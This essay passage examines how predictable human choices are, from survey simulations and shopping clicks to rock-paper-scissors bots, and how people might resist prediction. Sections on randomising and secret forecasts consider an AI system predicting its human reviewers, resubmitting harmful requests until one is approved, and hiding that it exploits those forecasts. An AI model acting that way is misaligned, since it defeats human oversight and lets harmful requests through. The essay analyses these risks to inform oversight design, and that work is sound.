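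Forecasts for whole groups have smaller errors. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* compares predicted and actual distributions of answers among groups of Europeans. On held-out questions from the kinds of survey its model was trained on, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. But using the national distribution for every group gave an error of 5.6%, so here too most of the apparent precision comes from that baseline.

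### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation built to answer as one particular person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares digital twins with the people they represent. In one part of the study, which used a questionnaire about how people handle information when making decisions, the overall correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.46. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none. The square of 0.46 is about 0.21, so the twins' answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the people's.

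This correlation can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' 87%, which looks much better but measures accuracy. A guess that is right only because almost everyone gives the same answer raises accuracy but not correlation, and most of the 87% comes from guesses that would have been right without any information about the individual. Correlations also need a baseline. On a personality test, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for simulations that used interviews and surveys, but demographics alone gave 0.73. That is surprisingly high for so little information about the person, probably because patterns most people share, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than anxious, raise the correlation.

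*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also shows that a twin can be accurate without being much use. On one question, 71.5% of people and 99.8% of their twins chose the recommended answer, which was to combine the available information. The twins must therefore have matched their humans about 71–72% of the time, no better than guessing the recommended answer for everybody. They could identify almost none of the 28.5% of people who answered differently, for whom a personal prediction would be worth having.

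The simulated players in Park and colleagues' games had a similar fault, and together the two results suggest that language models tend to portray people as more sensible than they are. One remedy is to judge twins on several measures at once. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests four language models this way, comparing their accuracy and several kinds of correlation against 1,000 random simulations. It also checks whether answers that are correlated in people are correlated in the twins.

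### Shopping, one click at a time

A person on a shopping website can search, read reviews, choose a size, open any of dozens of products or leave, whereas surveys and laboratory games offer a short list of answers. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a shopper's next action from the page and the actions so far, using 31,865 real sessions from 3,526 customers of an online shop. Models without special training could not predict it accurately. Training on records of real sessions helped substantially, as training on human choices did for Centaur.

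The shop's records didn't show why customers acted as they did, so the researchers had a model invent a reason for each action and used these reasons in training. The invented reasons may improve the model's predictions, but they aren't evidence of what the customers were thinking. *OPeRA* (2025) partly fills this gap with a smaller set of 527 sessions that includes shoppers' reasons and profiles alongside their actions.

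The task is difficult partly because the clicks recorded in *OPeRA* are spread across many types. Reviews get the most clicks, but only 20.8%, so a predictor that always guessed "reviews" would be wrong almost four times in five. Searches follow at 15.1% and product options at 13.9%. Without any information about the session, the type of the next click has an entropy of about 3.4 bits, roughly the same as an even choice among ten types. Even a predictor that gets the type right may choose the wrong product.

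Predicting whether each of the same clicks is a purchase would be far easier. Only 6.4% of them are, so a predictor that always answers "no" would be right 93.6% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise this predictor as 94% accurate, even though it would never identify a buyer.

Small errors also add up over a session, which in *OPeRA* averages 11 actions. A predictor that was right 90% of the time at each step, independently, would get all 11 actions right in only 31% of sessions (0.9¹¹). At 50% per step, it would do so in about one session in 2,000. This matters when a company wants to simulate a whole website visit, because the simulation continues from its own predictions, and an early mistake can put it on a page the real customer never opened.

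Researchers are trying to improve on this. For example, *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) cites work that rewards models during training when they reproduce shoppers' behaviour. But simulated customers could also be useful without predicting every click correctly. A retailer that wants to know which of two page designs sells more may only need the simulated group to respond to the change in the same way as the real group.

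### Predicting people's lives

Predictions spanning years have been less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams used the same data to predict the same six outcomes for families in a long-running American study that follows children from birth. VentureBeat lists the outcomes as the child's school grades and grit, eviction, job training, layoffs and material hardship. Some of these depend on other people's decisions as much as on the family's own, so the challenge tested predictions of life outcomes more than of choices.

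*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that even the best predictions from the participating teams were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The teams had rich data and used machine-learning methods designed for prediction. The organisers scored every team on the same task in the same way, so one team's mistakes can't explain the poor results.

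The size of a prediction's error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's method. Families that were hard for one team to predict were generally hard for the others. If the teams' methods had been the main problem, different methods should have failed on different families.

This pattern has a few possible explanations. The survey may have left out something important, such as a relative who could help with the rent. An unforeseeable event, such as an illness or an employer closing, may have happened after the researchers collected the data. Or there may have been too few similar families for any method to learn from. Any of these would make the same families hard for everyone to predict, so we can't tell from the pattern which was responsible. Better data collection could fill in missing information, and data on more families could provide more similar cases, but neither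 would do much about unforeseeable events after the survey.

Later models are much more capable than those of 2020, but they face the same problem if they start from the same survey. A language model might learn more from an interview than from a table of answers, for example by noticing how precarious a family's housing is. Park and colleagues' results give some reason to think so, because adding interviews to surveys improved their predictions. But they predicted opinions that people held at about the time of the interview, so we can't assume the same accuracy for events several years later. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* concludes only that prediction has practical limits in some settings.

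### Commercial claims

Several companies sell predictions of human behaviour and advertise accuracies well above those in the research. UA.News' *42AI raises $62.5 million for human behavior model*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an Israeli start-up whose customers include ten large brokerage firms. Its system uses records of each brokerage client's trades, transfers and customer support calls, including tone of voice, to estimate how likely the client is to make various decisions under different market conditions.

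42AI claims 98% accuracy in forecasting trades. Its chief executive, Amit Gal-Or, explained that this means the flow of trading falls within the model's predicted range. It does not mean the model correctly predicts 98% of individual trades. As with the office workers' tea, a total can be easy to forecast when individual choices are not. If a broker has 10,000 clients, each with an independent 10% chance of selling on a given day, the number of sellers will fall between about 930 and 1,070 on 98% of days. Someone who knew only the 10% figure could forecast that range every day with 98% accuracy without knowing who would sell.

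The width of the range also matters, because a forecast of "between zero and 10,000 sellers" would be right every day. Real clients react to the same news, so the number of sellers would vary much more than in this example. A forecast that stayed narrow and reliable during a market panic would be impressive. To judge the 98%, a customer would need to know how wide the ranges were and how well a simple rule, such as repeating last week's range, would have done.

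The company also reports an F1 score of 0.8 to 0.85 for the direction and volume of trading. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts an event with how many of the actual events it catches. This score also needs a baseline for comparison. If clients were net buyers on 70% of days, a rule that predicted "net buying" every day would be right 70% of the time and catch every net-buying day, for an F1 score of 0.82.

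More detailed evidence is available for a related model. *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to predict how individuals respond to dilemmas involving trust, conflict and risk. Ehud Ezra, one of the paper's co-authors, is 42AI's chief technology officer. The study recruited volunteers through an app, aiming for 2,500. They took psychological tests and answered questions about some of 55 scenarios, a few hypothetical and others drawn from their own lives. The researchers trained the model on three quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest.

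Most questions had five possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. When the input included five personality traits, Llama 3.1 8B was right 42% of the time before the extra training and 48% after it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did about as well as the trained model, at 46%. With 20 traits, the trained model reached 62%, and adding more made no difference.

Some answers were much more common than others, so 20% is a weak baseline. Yellin and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy separately for each answer and took the average. By this measure, the trained model scored only 31% with five traits, up from 24% before training. A predictor that always gave the same answer would score 20%.

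The improvement from five traits to 20 is more encouraging, but the model might have learned how particular people tend to answer, without learning how their traits relate to their answers. The researchers held out scenarios, which does not by itself stop the same person from appearing in both training and testing. Even if each trait had only two levels, 20 traits would allow more than a million profiles, so a profile could identify almost every volunteer. Learning individual people's habits would also fit with the lack of improvement beyond 20 traits. Testing the model on new people as well as new scenarios would show whether this happened.

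Other companies make similar claims. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) examines Thorsten-4, a model from the New York company millionways that analyses interviews, emails and calls, with a claimed accuracy of 90%. The article also cites a review of research on more than 85,000 people, in which counts of different types of words explained about 5% of the variation in psychological measures. This doesn't refute the claim, because a modern language model can use far more than word counts, but it suggests that 90% would be a remarkable result if it referred to difficult choices by individuals.

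At least one seller is more cautious. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* that a co-founder of Aaru, another start-up in this market, tells potential clients, "Do not trust our model." A client can act on that advice by asking for predictions in advance and comparing them with what people then do.

### Why familiar choices are easier

Much of the difference between these results comes from how many past examples of the same choice the predictor has. Centaur's training data contain an average of 178 choices per person and about 67,000 per experiment. With 100 of a person's choices, a predictor can usually estimate how often they pick each option to within about ten percentage points, and it can learn how people react to a win or a loss from thousands of choices by other people. The Fragile Families data contain only one answer per family about whether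 it faced eviction in the period being predicted.

Choices are also harder to predict further ahead. If families each have a 2% chance every month of some upheaval that no survey could foresee, about three in four will have had at least one after six years. On a smaller scale, a tip from a friend can change what a trader does, and 42AI's founders acknowledge that their model is less accurate when it lacks this kind of context.

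Repetition alone does not make a choice predictable. Many people shop online every week, yet their next click is hard to predict because they have so many options and the page keeps changing. Survey answers are easier to predict, even when a person has never answered the question before, because there are only a few options and the person's views on related subjects give a good indication of which they will pick. These studies differ in their participants, data and scoring, so comparing them can't show exactly how much each factor contributes.

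By this reasoning, when someone approves or rejects hundreds of similar requests a week, their choices are among the easiest to predict, at least until an unusual request arrives.

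## Whether people can make themselves hard to predict

Someone who approves or rejects hundreds of similar requests a week could try to become less predictable by randomising in their head, flipping a coin, or hiding information from the predictor. People who randomise in their heads leave patterns that a machine can find, although they randomise better when an opponent is trying to exploit them. Coin flips leave no patterns, but deciding by coin means ignoring any reasons for preferring one option. People who hide information can still act on their reasons, but hiding it often fails because similar information is available elsewhere.

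### Randomising in one's head

When psychologists ask people to invent a series of coin tosses, the result usually has about as many heads as tails but switches between them too often. People tend to end runs early, whereas a fair coin tossed 20 times has a 77% chance of landing the same way at least four times in a row. *Not That Bad After All*, a study of 398 people in three age groups, traces the extra switching to limited short-term memory. People try to make the stretch they can remember look typical of a coin, and a short stretch has to switch often to keep heads and tails balanced.

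The economist Matthew Rabin modelled this habit as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with four balls marked "heads" and four marked "tails", the two are equally likely on the first draw. After one head, four of the seven remaining balls are tails, so the chance of tails is 57%. After two heads in a row, it is 67%. The urn refills at random moments, which stops the odds from becoming too extreme.

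This habit gives a predictor only a small advantage. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) analysed 21,975 strings of eight invented coin tosses from 471 people. To encourage effort, the researchers told participants that they would pay only for strings that a program could not confidently identify as human. Models then had to forecast the eighth toss from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports scores between 0.2491 and 0.2495 for Rabin's model and a related one. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) puts the best achievable score on human coin tosses slightly above 0.24.

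To convert these scores into accuracy, suppose that a forecaster correctly gives one side a probability of ½ + *d*. The expected Brier score is then ¼ − *d*². A score of 0.24 means that *d* is 0.1, so the forecaster is right about 60% of the time. At 0.2491, *d* is 0.03 and the accuracy is 53%. (If *d* varies from one string to the next, the accuracy is somewhat lower.)

Fudenberg and colleagues used one rule for everybody, so a predictor that had studied a particular person might do better than 60%. They also removed a quarter of the strings by excluding people who had repeated any string more than five times, and those people were presumably easier to predict.

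Even a single choice can be predictable when someone is trying to avoid the obvious. *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011) describes a game in which one player hides a treasure in one of four boxes, labelled A, B, A and A from left to right, and another player opens one box. Of 1,129 hiders, 36% chose the third box. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that these hiders rejected the B box and the two end boxes because they stood out, which left only the third. A seeker who always opened the third box would find the treasure 36% of the time, compared with 25% for a seeker who chose at random.

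Eliaz and Rubinstein's experiment used matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the main version, 55 pairs of students played 24 rounds for 50 cents a win. One student chose 0 or 1, and the other tried to guess which. The guessers won about 53% of the rounds, but they won slightly less than half when they had to move first.

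But a nearly even score does not show that people are choosing at random. Suppose that in 60% of rounds each player chooses 1, independently of the other. The guesser then wins 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A guesser who noticed the other player's habit and always said 1 would win 60%.

### Playing against a machine

Computers can track more habits than a human guesser can. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had 194 students each play 300 rounds of the game against one of eight bots. Each bot looked for one kind of pattern in the student's moves, used it to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat that move. The researchers told the students nothing about their opponent.

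The simplest bots kept only three counts. One such bot counted how often the student repeated a move, changed to the move that beats it, or changed to the move that loses to it. Other bots kept separate counts for different circumstances, such as after a win, a tie or a loss, and the most complex kept 27 counts.

| Counts kept | Example of a pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (two bots) | How often the student repeats a move | Students beat both bots, with 39 of 47 finishing ahead |
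| 9 (three bots) | What the student does after a win, tie or loss | Students beat one bot and were about even with the other two |
| 27 (three bots) | What the student plays after each pair of their own moves | All three bots won, and only 8 of 46 students avoided defeat by the best two |

The average margin ranged from about 50 wins in the students' favour to about 50 in the bot's. These bots won a round exactly when they had predicted the student's move correctly. If a third of the 300 rounds were ties, a bot that finished 50 wins ahead won 125 rounds and the student won 75. The bot's predictions would then have been right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is far from perfect, but it was enough to beat most of the students.

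The students who beat the simple bots did more than hide their own habits, since random play would only have produced a draw on average. A bot that always counters a player's most common change of move is predictable, and many students evidently learned to anticipate its moves and beat them. The complex patterns in their own play seem to have been too hard for students to notice or change. In surveys after the game, students who faced the complex bots reported trying as hard as the others.

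*Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) seems at first to contradict this result. The researchers asked students to produce a random series of 200 rocks, papers and scissors, then play 200 rounds against a computer, and then produce another random series. During the game, the computer searched each student's past moves and results for patterns. The researchers warned some students about this and told them they had to be as random as possible to win.

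Wong and colleagues measured randomness with a compression program, which shortens a series by replacing repeated patterns with codes. During the game, the students' moves were on average about as hard to compress as random numbers from a computer. The warning made no detectable difference. After the game, the students' series were again easier to compress, but still had longer runs than at the start.

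Yet most students in this experiment also lost. They started with 100 points, gained one for each win and lost one for each defeat, so a random player would have finished with about 100. The students averaged 76 points without the warning and 79 with it, and only 7 of the 99 finished ahead of the computer. The computer also got a point whenever a student missed the half-second deadline, but even with that handicap, a random player would have finished ahead in about 38% of games.

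Moves can be impossible to compress and still be predictable. If a player always copies the opponent's last move and the opponent plays at random, the copied moves are random too, and no compression program can shorten them. But anyone who saw the opponent's last move can predict the player's next one with certainty. Wong and colleagues' compression program used only the students' moves, while the computer opponent also used the wins, losses and ties.

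Their test was also lenient, because it checked whether the average score of about 50 students fell within the range that contains the scores of 95% of single random series. An average of 50 random series would vary about seven times less than a single one, so the students' average could fall within that range and still be clearly lower than a random average. The experiment is good evidence that competition makes people more random, but weaker evidence that they become as random as a computer.

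A program that learns more flexibly does not always beat people by a wider margin. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 298 people each played 300 rounds against a small neural network. The network used each side's last two moves and adjusted itself after every round. On average, people lost 15 more rounds than they won. Their results varied about twice as much as chance would explain, so some people were probably much harder to predict than others.

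Arai and colleagues found that players seemed to follow a simple rule for a few rounds and then abruptly change to another. Players did better just after a change, when what the network had learned was out of date. However, each player had a characteristic set of rules, so a predictor that knew this set from earlier games might need only a round or two to recognise which rule the player had switched to.

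Averages over many people can hide these personal habits. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), 40 people played against a computer whose moves had no pattern to exploit. As a group, the players came close to random play, but only 9 of the 40 showed no detectable habit in low-stakes rounds, and only 11 in high-stakes rounds. After a win, for example, some people tended to repeat their move and others tended to change it, and these opposite habits partly cancel out in the average. Some of the apparent habits may be due to chance, since the researchers ran several tests on each person.

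These opponents relied mainly on what a player had done in the current game, which lasted at most 300 rounds. A model trained on many other people's games, much as Centaur was trained on other people's choices in experiments, could start with better guesses and might win by more. A predictor of someone's decisions at work could also have years of records of that person's past decisions.

### Learning to be random

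People can become more random if someone shows them their mistakes. In *Can People Behave "Randomly?"* (Neuringer, 1986), seven students typed 1s and 2s in sets of 100, as randomly as they could. At first, every student failed at least two of five statistical tests of randomness. Neuringer then began showing them after each set how their results on these tests compared with those of a computer's random numbers, and suggested ways to improve. After an average of less than six hours of this training, all seven passed all five tests.

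In another experiment, four high-school students learned to pass ten tests in less than 35 hours. Neuringer then joined each student's last 60 sets into a single series of 6,000 digits and looked for patterns that the training hadn't covered. All four students failed the tests for patterns that stretched across four or five digits. They had learned to remove the patterns they received feedback on, but others remained. More practice might remove those too. Neuringer reports that he learned to pass 30 tests himself, but no set of tests can rule out every pattern.

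When the original seven students tried again without feedback, they kept some of the skill. Two still passed all five tests, and the seven failed one test on average, compared with four before training. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the extra randomness vanished after the game. The results may differ because Neuringer's students had hours of practice and could see exactly what was wrong, while Wong and colleagues' students saw only whether they had won.

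Professional athletes may get enough practice from competition to learn to randomise. Brockbank and Vul cite studies of tennis serves and penalty kicks suggesting that professionals can do this very well. But players find out at once when an opponent guesses correctly, while someone who reviews an AI system's requests may never learn that the system predicted a decision, or which habit made it predictable.

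### Letting a coin decide

*Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* describes an exercise in which students each typed a thousand 0s and 1s by hand for a very simple neural network to predict. The network generally did better than chance, but it predicted only 50% of the digits correctly for some students, who later admitted using random-number generators, the digits of π and similar aids.

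Matching pennies shows why a random device works so well. Suppose that a player tosses a fair coin and plays whatever comes up. The predictor guesses heads with some probability *g*, which may depend on everything it knows about the player. It is right if it guesses heads and the coin shows heads, or if it guesses tails and the coin shows tails. The probability of being right is therefore

*g* × ½ + (1 − *g*) × ½ = ½.

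The result is the same for every value of *g*, so no strategy does better than 50%. Neither greater intelligence nor a perfect model of the player's brain helps, because the coin determines the choice. With three equally likely options, as in rock, paper, scissors, the limit is one in three.

This guarantee holds only if the predictor cannot see the coin, or anything that reveals how it will land, before guessing. As Neuringer points out, an observer who saw the coin just before the player responded could predict every response. Similarly, if a computer program generates random-looking numbers from a formula and a starting value, anyone who knows the formula and the value can reproduce the numbers. The digits of π are even easier to predict, because a predictor only needs to recognise them.

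The player also has to follow the coin flips. If someone prefers heads and ignores a third of the tails, they will choose heads 67% of the time, and a predictor that always guesses heads will be right just as often.

A chatbot is not a safe substitute for a real coin. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* asked several language models for series of 20 tosses and tried to predict the eighth toss from the first seven. Most of the models were more predictable than people, even with settings that made their output more varied. Newer models may do better, but a real coin or a well-designed random-number generator avoids the problem.

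Randomising protects a player against a stronger opponent, but it also gives up the chance to exploit a weaker opponent's mistakes. When Sundvall and Dyson's participants played against a computer that usually followed a simple rule, they won 49% of the rounds, whereas they would have won only a third by playing randomly.

Unpredictable decisions may also be of little use if the other side can try again. Suppose a reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to approve each request. A system that submits the same harmful request five times has a 97% chance of getting it approved at least once, even though nobody can predict any single decision.

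### The cost of ignoring reasons

The main disadvantage of deciding by coin toss is that the choice no longer depends on which option is better. Suppose that a reviewer judges 95% of requests correctly and a predictor forecasts every judgement correctly. If the reviewer starts deciding a random 20% of requests by coin toss, the predictor can be right only 90% of the time, because it will mispredict half of the tosses. But the reviewer's accuracy will also fall by nine percentage points, to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

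More generally, if the reviewer judges a share *q* of requests correctly and decides a share *r* by coin toss, the predictor's accuracy falls by *r*/2 and the reviewer's by *r*(*q* − ½). The reviewer's accuracy stays the same only when *q* is ½, when their judgement is no better than a coin toss. If *q* is 60%, making the predictor wrong on another 10% of requests lowers the reviewer's accuracy by only two percentage points. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly approving a request would be a disaster and wrongly rejecting it a nuisance, the reviewer should not toss a coin even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

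A person can therefore randomise without risking a worse choice only between options they consider equally good. Wong and colleagues give the example of picking a carton of milk from a shelf of identical ones. The shopper would lose nothing by flipping a coin, but there is usually little reason to care whether someone can predict which carton they will take.

In a contest, however, a choice can be worth keeping secret even when the options are equally good. Neither heads nor tails is better in matching pennies, but a player whose choice is predictable will lose. Choosing which of several similar cases to inspect can pose the same problem, which is why random audits are attractive. The final decision about a request usually does not, because there are reasons to approve or reject it. We also want some of these decisions to be predictable, because a system has less reason to make harmful requests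 if it can be certain they will be rejected.

Irrational behavior can be predictable, because it isn't necessarily random. Some writers overlook this when they suggest that people could defeat a superintelligent AI by being too impulsive and irrational for it to predict. Brockbank and Vul's bots counted what students did, whether or not it was rational, so a foolish habit would have shown up in the counts as clearly as a sensible one. Impulses can follow patterns too. According to Sundvall and Dyson, for example, studies of games like rock, paper, scissors commonly find that people change their move after losing.

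Someone whose beliefs and goals really did change from moment to moment might be harder to predict, but without the guarantee of unpredictability that a fair coin provides. Like someone who decided by tossing a coin, they would struggle to carry out any plan against the AI, and as a reviewer they would approve harmful requests arbitrarily.

People who think very differently from one another are plausibly harder to predict than people who think alike, because the predictor has to learn about each of them separately. This fits Park and colleagues' simulations, which needed more than demographics to predict individuals well. But a long interview improved the predictions considerably, so unusual people may still be predictable, though the predictor would need more information about them.

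People can also be unpredictable while acting on good reasons, if the predictor doesn't know those reasons. A reviewer who calls a supplier before approving a payment may learn something that isn't in any record of past approvals. This avoids the drawback of deciding by coin flip, but it depends on keeping the information from the predictor.

### Hiding information

Withholding personal data can remove most of a predictor's advantage over the baseline, as happened when Park and colleagues gave their simulations only demographics. But even someone who reveals nothing is predictable on questions that almost everyone answers the same way.

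Hiding a single fact is less effective, because a predictor can often infer it from other facts. For example, Park and colleagues' simulations predicted many of the withheld survey answers from the rest.

How much someone must hide depends on how much other evidence there is. Suppose 10% of a website's users are about to change jobs, so the odds for a given user are 1 to 9. The site has three independent pieces of evidence about this user, each of which triples the odds. Together they raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If the user hides one piece, the probability falls to 50%, and if they hide two, it falls to 25%.

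If the site shows job advertisements only to users with a probability above 70%, hiding one piece of evidence is enough to avoid them, but a few more visits could replace it. With six such pieces, the probability is almost 99%, and the user would have to hide four to get below 70%. The user would also need to know which pieces matter. Brockbank and Vul raise a similar concern about explanations of automated decisions, such as a refused loan. An explanation is supposed to help people change the behaviour that led to the decision, but their experiment suggests that people may be unable to if the pattern is complex.

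Regular habits are especially hard to hide. If the tea drinker from earlier deletes almost every record but leaves one coffee visible, anyone who knows the routine can predict every later coffee by counting forward five working days at a time. Deleting only the coffees wouldn't help, because the gaps would show which days had coffee. To hide the routine, the drinker would have to delete teas too, in a way that doesn't depend on the day.

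Other people's records can also fill gaps in a person's own. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell found clues to a person's next word in the posts of that person's contacts. Deleting one's own posts does not remove those clues. If the tea drinker always has Friday's coffee with a colleague who pays for both cups, the colleague's bank records may reveal the habit. Privacy therefore depends partly on what friends and colleagues share.

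This finding is limited evidence about other choices, because the study measured uncertainty about words, and friends often write about the same events and interests. Friends' posts may be much less useful for predicting whether someone will approve a payment. A colleague who handles similar payments under the same rules could be much more informative, even if the two people have never met.

### The right to object to profiling

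The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people some control over predictions about them. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their work performance, interests, behaviour or movements.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to profiling. If someone objects to profiling for direct marketing, the organisation must stop. In other cases, the right applies only if the organisation's legal justification is a task in the public interest or its own "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud. The person must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The organisation can then continue only if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or if it needs the data for legal claims. The right doesn't cover profiling that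 is necessary for a contract with the person or that relies on their consent, though they can withdraw that consent.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The article restricts how organisations use predictions more than whether they can make them. A decision is not fully automated if a manager makes it after genuinely considering a forecast.

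These rights also do little about information from other people. Someone can object to an organisation's use of their personal data, including a profile inferred from a friend's posts, but they can't make the friend stop posting. An objection doesn't remove the general patterns that a model has learned from strangers, either. At work, a reviewer might be able to stop their employer from profiling their decisions, but the employer would often have good grounds for keeping records of those decisions, for example to investigate mistakes. A predictor with access to those records could learn the reviewer's habits.

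## Predictions that the person knows about

Someone who learns what a predictor expects them to do can do something else. Defying every forecast seems a better defence than tossing a coin, because it makes every forecast wrong, while a predictor would still guess half of the tosses correctly. In the 1960s, some writers concluded from this that human choices must be unpredictable in principle. Their argument works for forecasts that the person hears before choosing, but it is much weaker for secret forecasts and often fails for published forecasts about large groups.

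### Doing the opposite

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a simple version of the argument. A voter is going to choose yes or no in a referendum, and a predictor has to write down which. There are three premises:

1. The predictor commits to a forecast at a set time before the vote.
2. The voter learns the forecast while there is still time to act on it.
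3. Whatever the forecast is, the voter does the opposite.

A voter who sees the forecast and always votes the opposite way will make it wrong, whether it is yes or no. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help, because neither answer would be correct.

The voter doesn't need any special kind of free will to prove a forecast wrong. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when fed the forecast "green" and a green light when fed "red". A short computer program could do the same. Philosophers disagree about what such counterpredictive devices mean for determinism, and *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that they have no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Whichever view is right, a forecast announced to the box will be wrong.

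People defy predictions less reliably than the box does. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven worked out that a person will defy every prediction only if they value surprising the predictor more than the largest difference in value between their options. For example, if lunch at one café is worth £8 to someone and lunch at another is worth £5, they will defy every prediction only if proving the predictor wrong is worth more than £3 to them.

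Surprise may be valuable enough in poker or in war to justify defying a prediction, but it rarely is when a decision has serious consequences of its own. For example, if a system tells a reviewer that they will reject a harmful request, the reviewer can prove it wrong only by approving the request. Scriven accepts that some people, such as those who are rational and benevolent, can remain predictable even after hearing the forecast.

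Scriven points out that if each forecast names a different option, a person can falsify at most one fewer forecast than there are options. If three people each forecast a different dish from a menu of three, one of them will be right, although nobody can say in advance which one.

### Keeping the forecast secret

Ismael's box is easy to predict for anyone who doesn't tell it their prediction. An onlooker who hears someone give it the forecast "green" can privately write down "red" and be right every time. Prediction is harder with more options, because an onlooker who knows that a contrarian won't choose one dish out of a hundred still has little idea which they will choose.

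A predictor may be able to work out what someone will choose but be unable to announce it correctly. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor always writes "0" when it cannot find a forecast that would come true. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can foresee that a contrarian, who always does the opposite of the forecast, will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote "1" instead, the contrarian would choose 0.

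The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay similarly distinguished what an onlooker can know from what the person can accept. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can calculate what someone's brain is about to do and writes a description for that person to read. If the description is about the person's breathing, the scientist can allow for the effect of reading it. But if it covers the part of the brain that will take in the description, believing it changes that part and makes the description out of date. The description is valid for the scientist as long as it stays secret, but the person would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called this "logical indeterminacy" and also set it out in the philosophy journal *Mind* the same year.

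The scientist could instead describe the brain as it will be once the person believes the description. *Grice's "Indeterminacy"*, a 2011 blog post by JLS that draws on an article by C. Tinker, recounts the dispute over this reply. MacKay agreed that the person would be right to believe the adjusted description, but argued that they wouldn't be wrong to reject it either, because rejecting it would make it false. The philosopher William Hasker objected that a scientist who knew enough could also foresee whether the person would believe it, so the person would have no real power to make it false. MacKay answered that he was asking what the person is rationally obliged to accept, not what they are psychologically able to reject.

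That answer protects MacKay's argument but makes it less relevant to forecasting. MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) grants that, if determinism is true, outside observers could in principle predict what people do. His argument is also about complete descriptions of a brain, and most forecasts are much less detailed. If a colleague tells the tea drinker to expect tea tomorrow, the drinker can believe it and still have tea.

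### Working out a secret forecast

Scriven wanted to reach the stronger conclusion that even a secret forecast can be impossible to get right. He noticed that people can often work out a forecast without being told it. For example, when an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully.

A person could also work out the prediction themselves. Suppose a contrarian has all the predictor's information and can do the same calculation before choosing. If the information implied that the contrarian would choose tea, they could discover this and choose coffee, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concludes that if the information is all true, it cannot imply any particular choice. The predictor can still guess, but has no grounds for confidence in the guess.

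Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof depends on an unstated assumption that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations in time. The predictor has to work out what the contrarian will do, including how the contrarian will try to reconstruct the forecast, and the contrarian has to reproduce the predictor's calculation. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish in time.

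For example, suppose that each side needs at least one more step of calculation than the other has. A contrarian with time for 1,000 steps will lose to a predictor with 1,001, because the predictor finishes and the contrarian has to choose without knowing the forecast. A contrarian with 1,002 steps would escape that predictor. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. Every predictor might therefore have some contrarian it can't predict, even if no contrarian can escape every predictor.

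The proof still fails if the contrarian has unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish.

This objection doesn't affect the version in which the predictor has to disclose its forecast. Ismael explains that the predictor then fails even with unlimited time and computing power, because the contrarian only has to hear the forecast and do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson point out that reversing the forecast before announcing it doesn't help either, because the contrarian will defy the final version however many times the predictor changes it.

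A person who wants to defy a large computer model's secret forecast usually can't work out what it is, because nobody can reproduce the model's calculations in their head. Scriven suggests that contrarians could employ observers to study their behaviour. Today, a reviewer could run a copy of the model, but the copy would need the same data as the original to reproduce its forecasts reliably.

A predictor that acts on a forecast may also reveal it and so lose its advantage. Scriven advises a predictor with secret information to wait to use it until the gain would be very large. If an AI system followed this advice, a long period with no sign that it was exploiting forecasts of its reviewers would be only weak evidence that it couldn't predict them.

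### Publishing a forecast about a crowd

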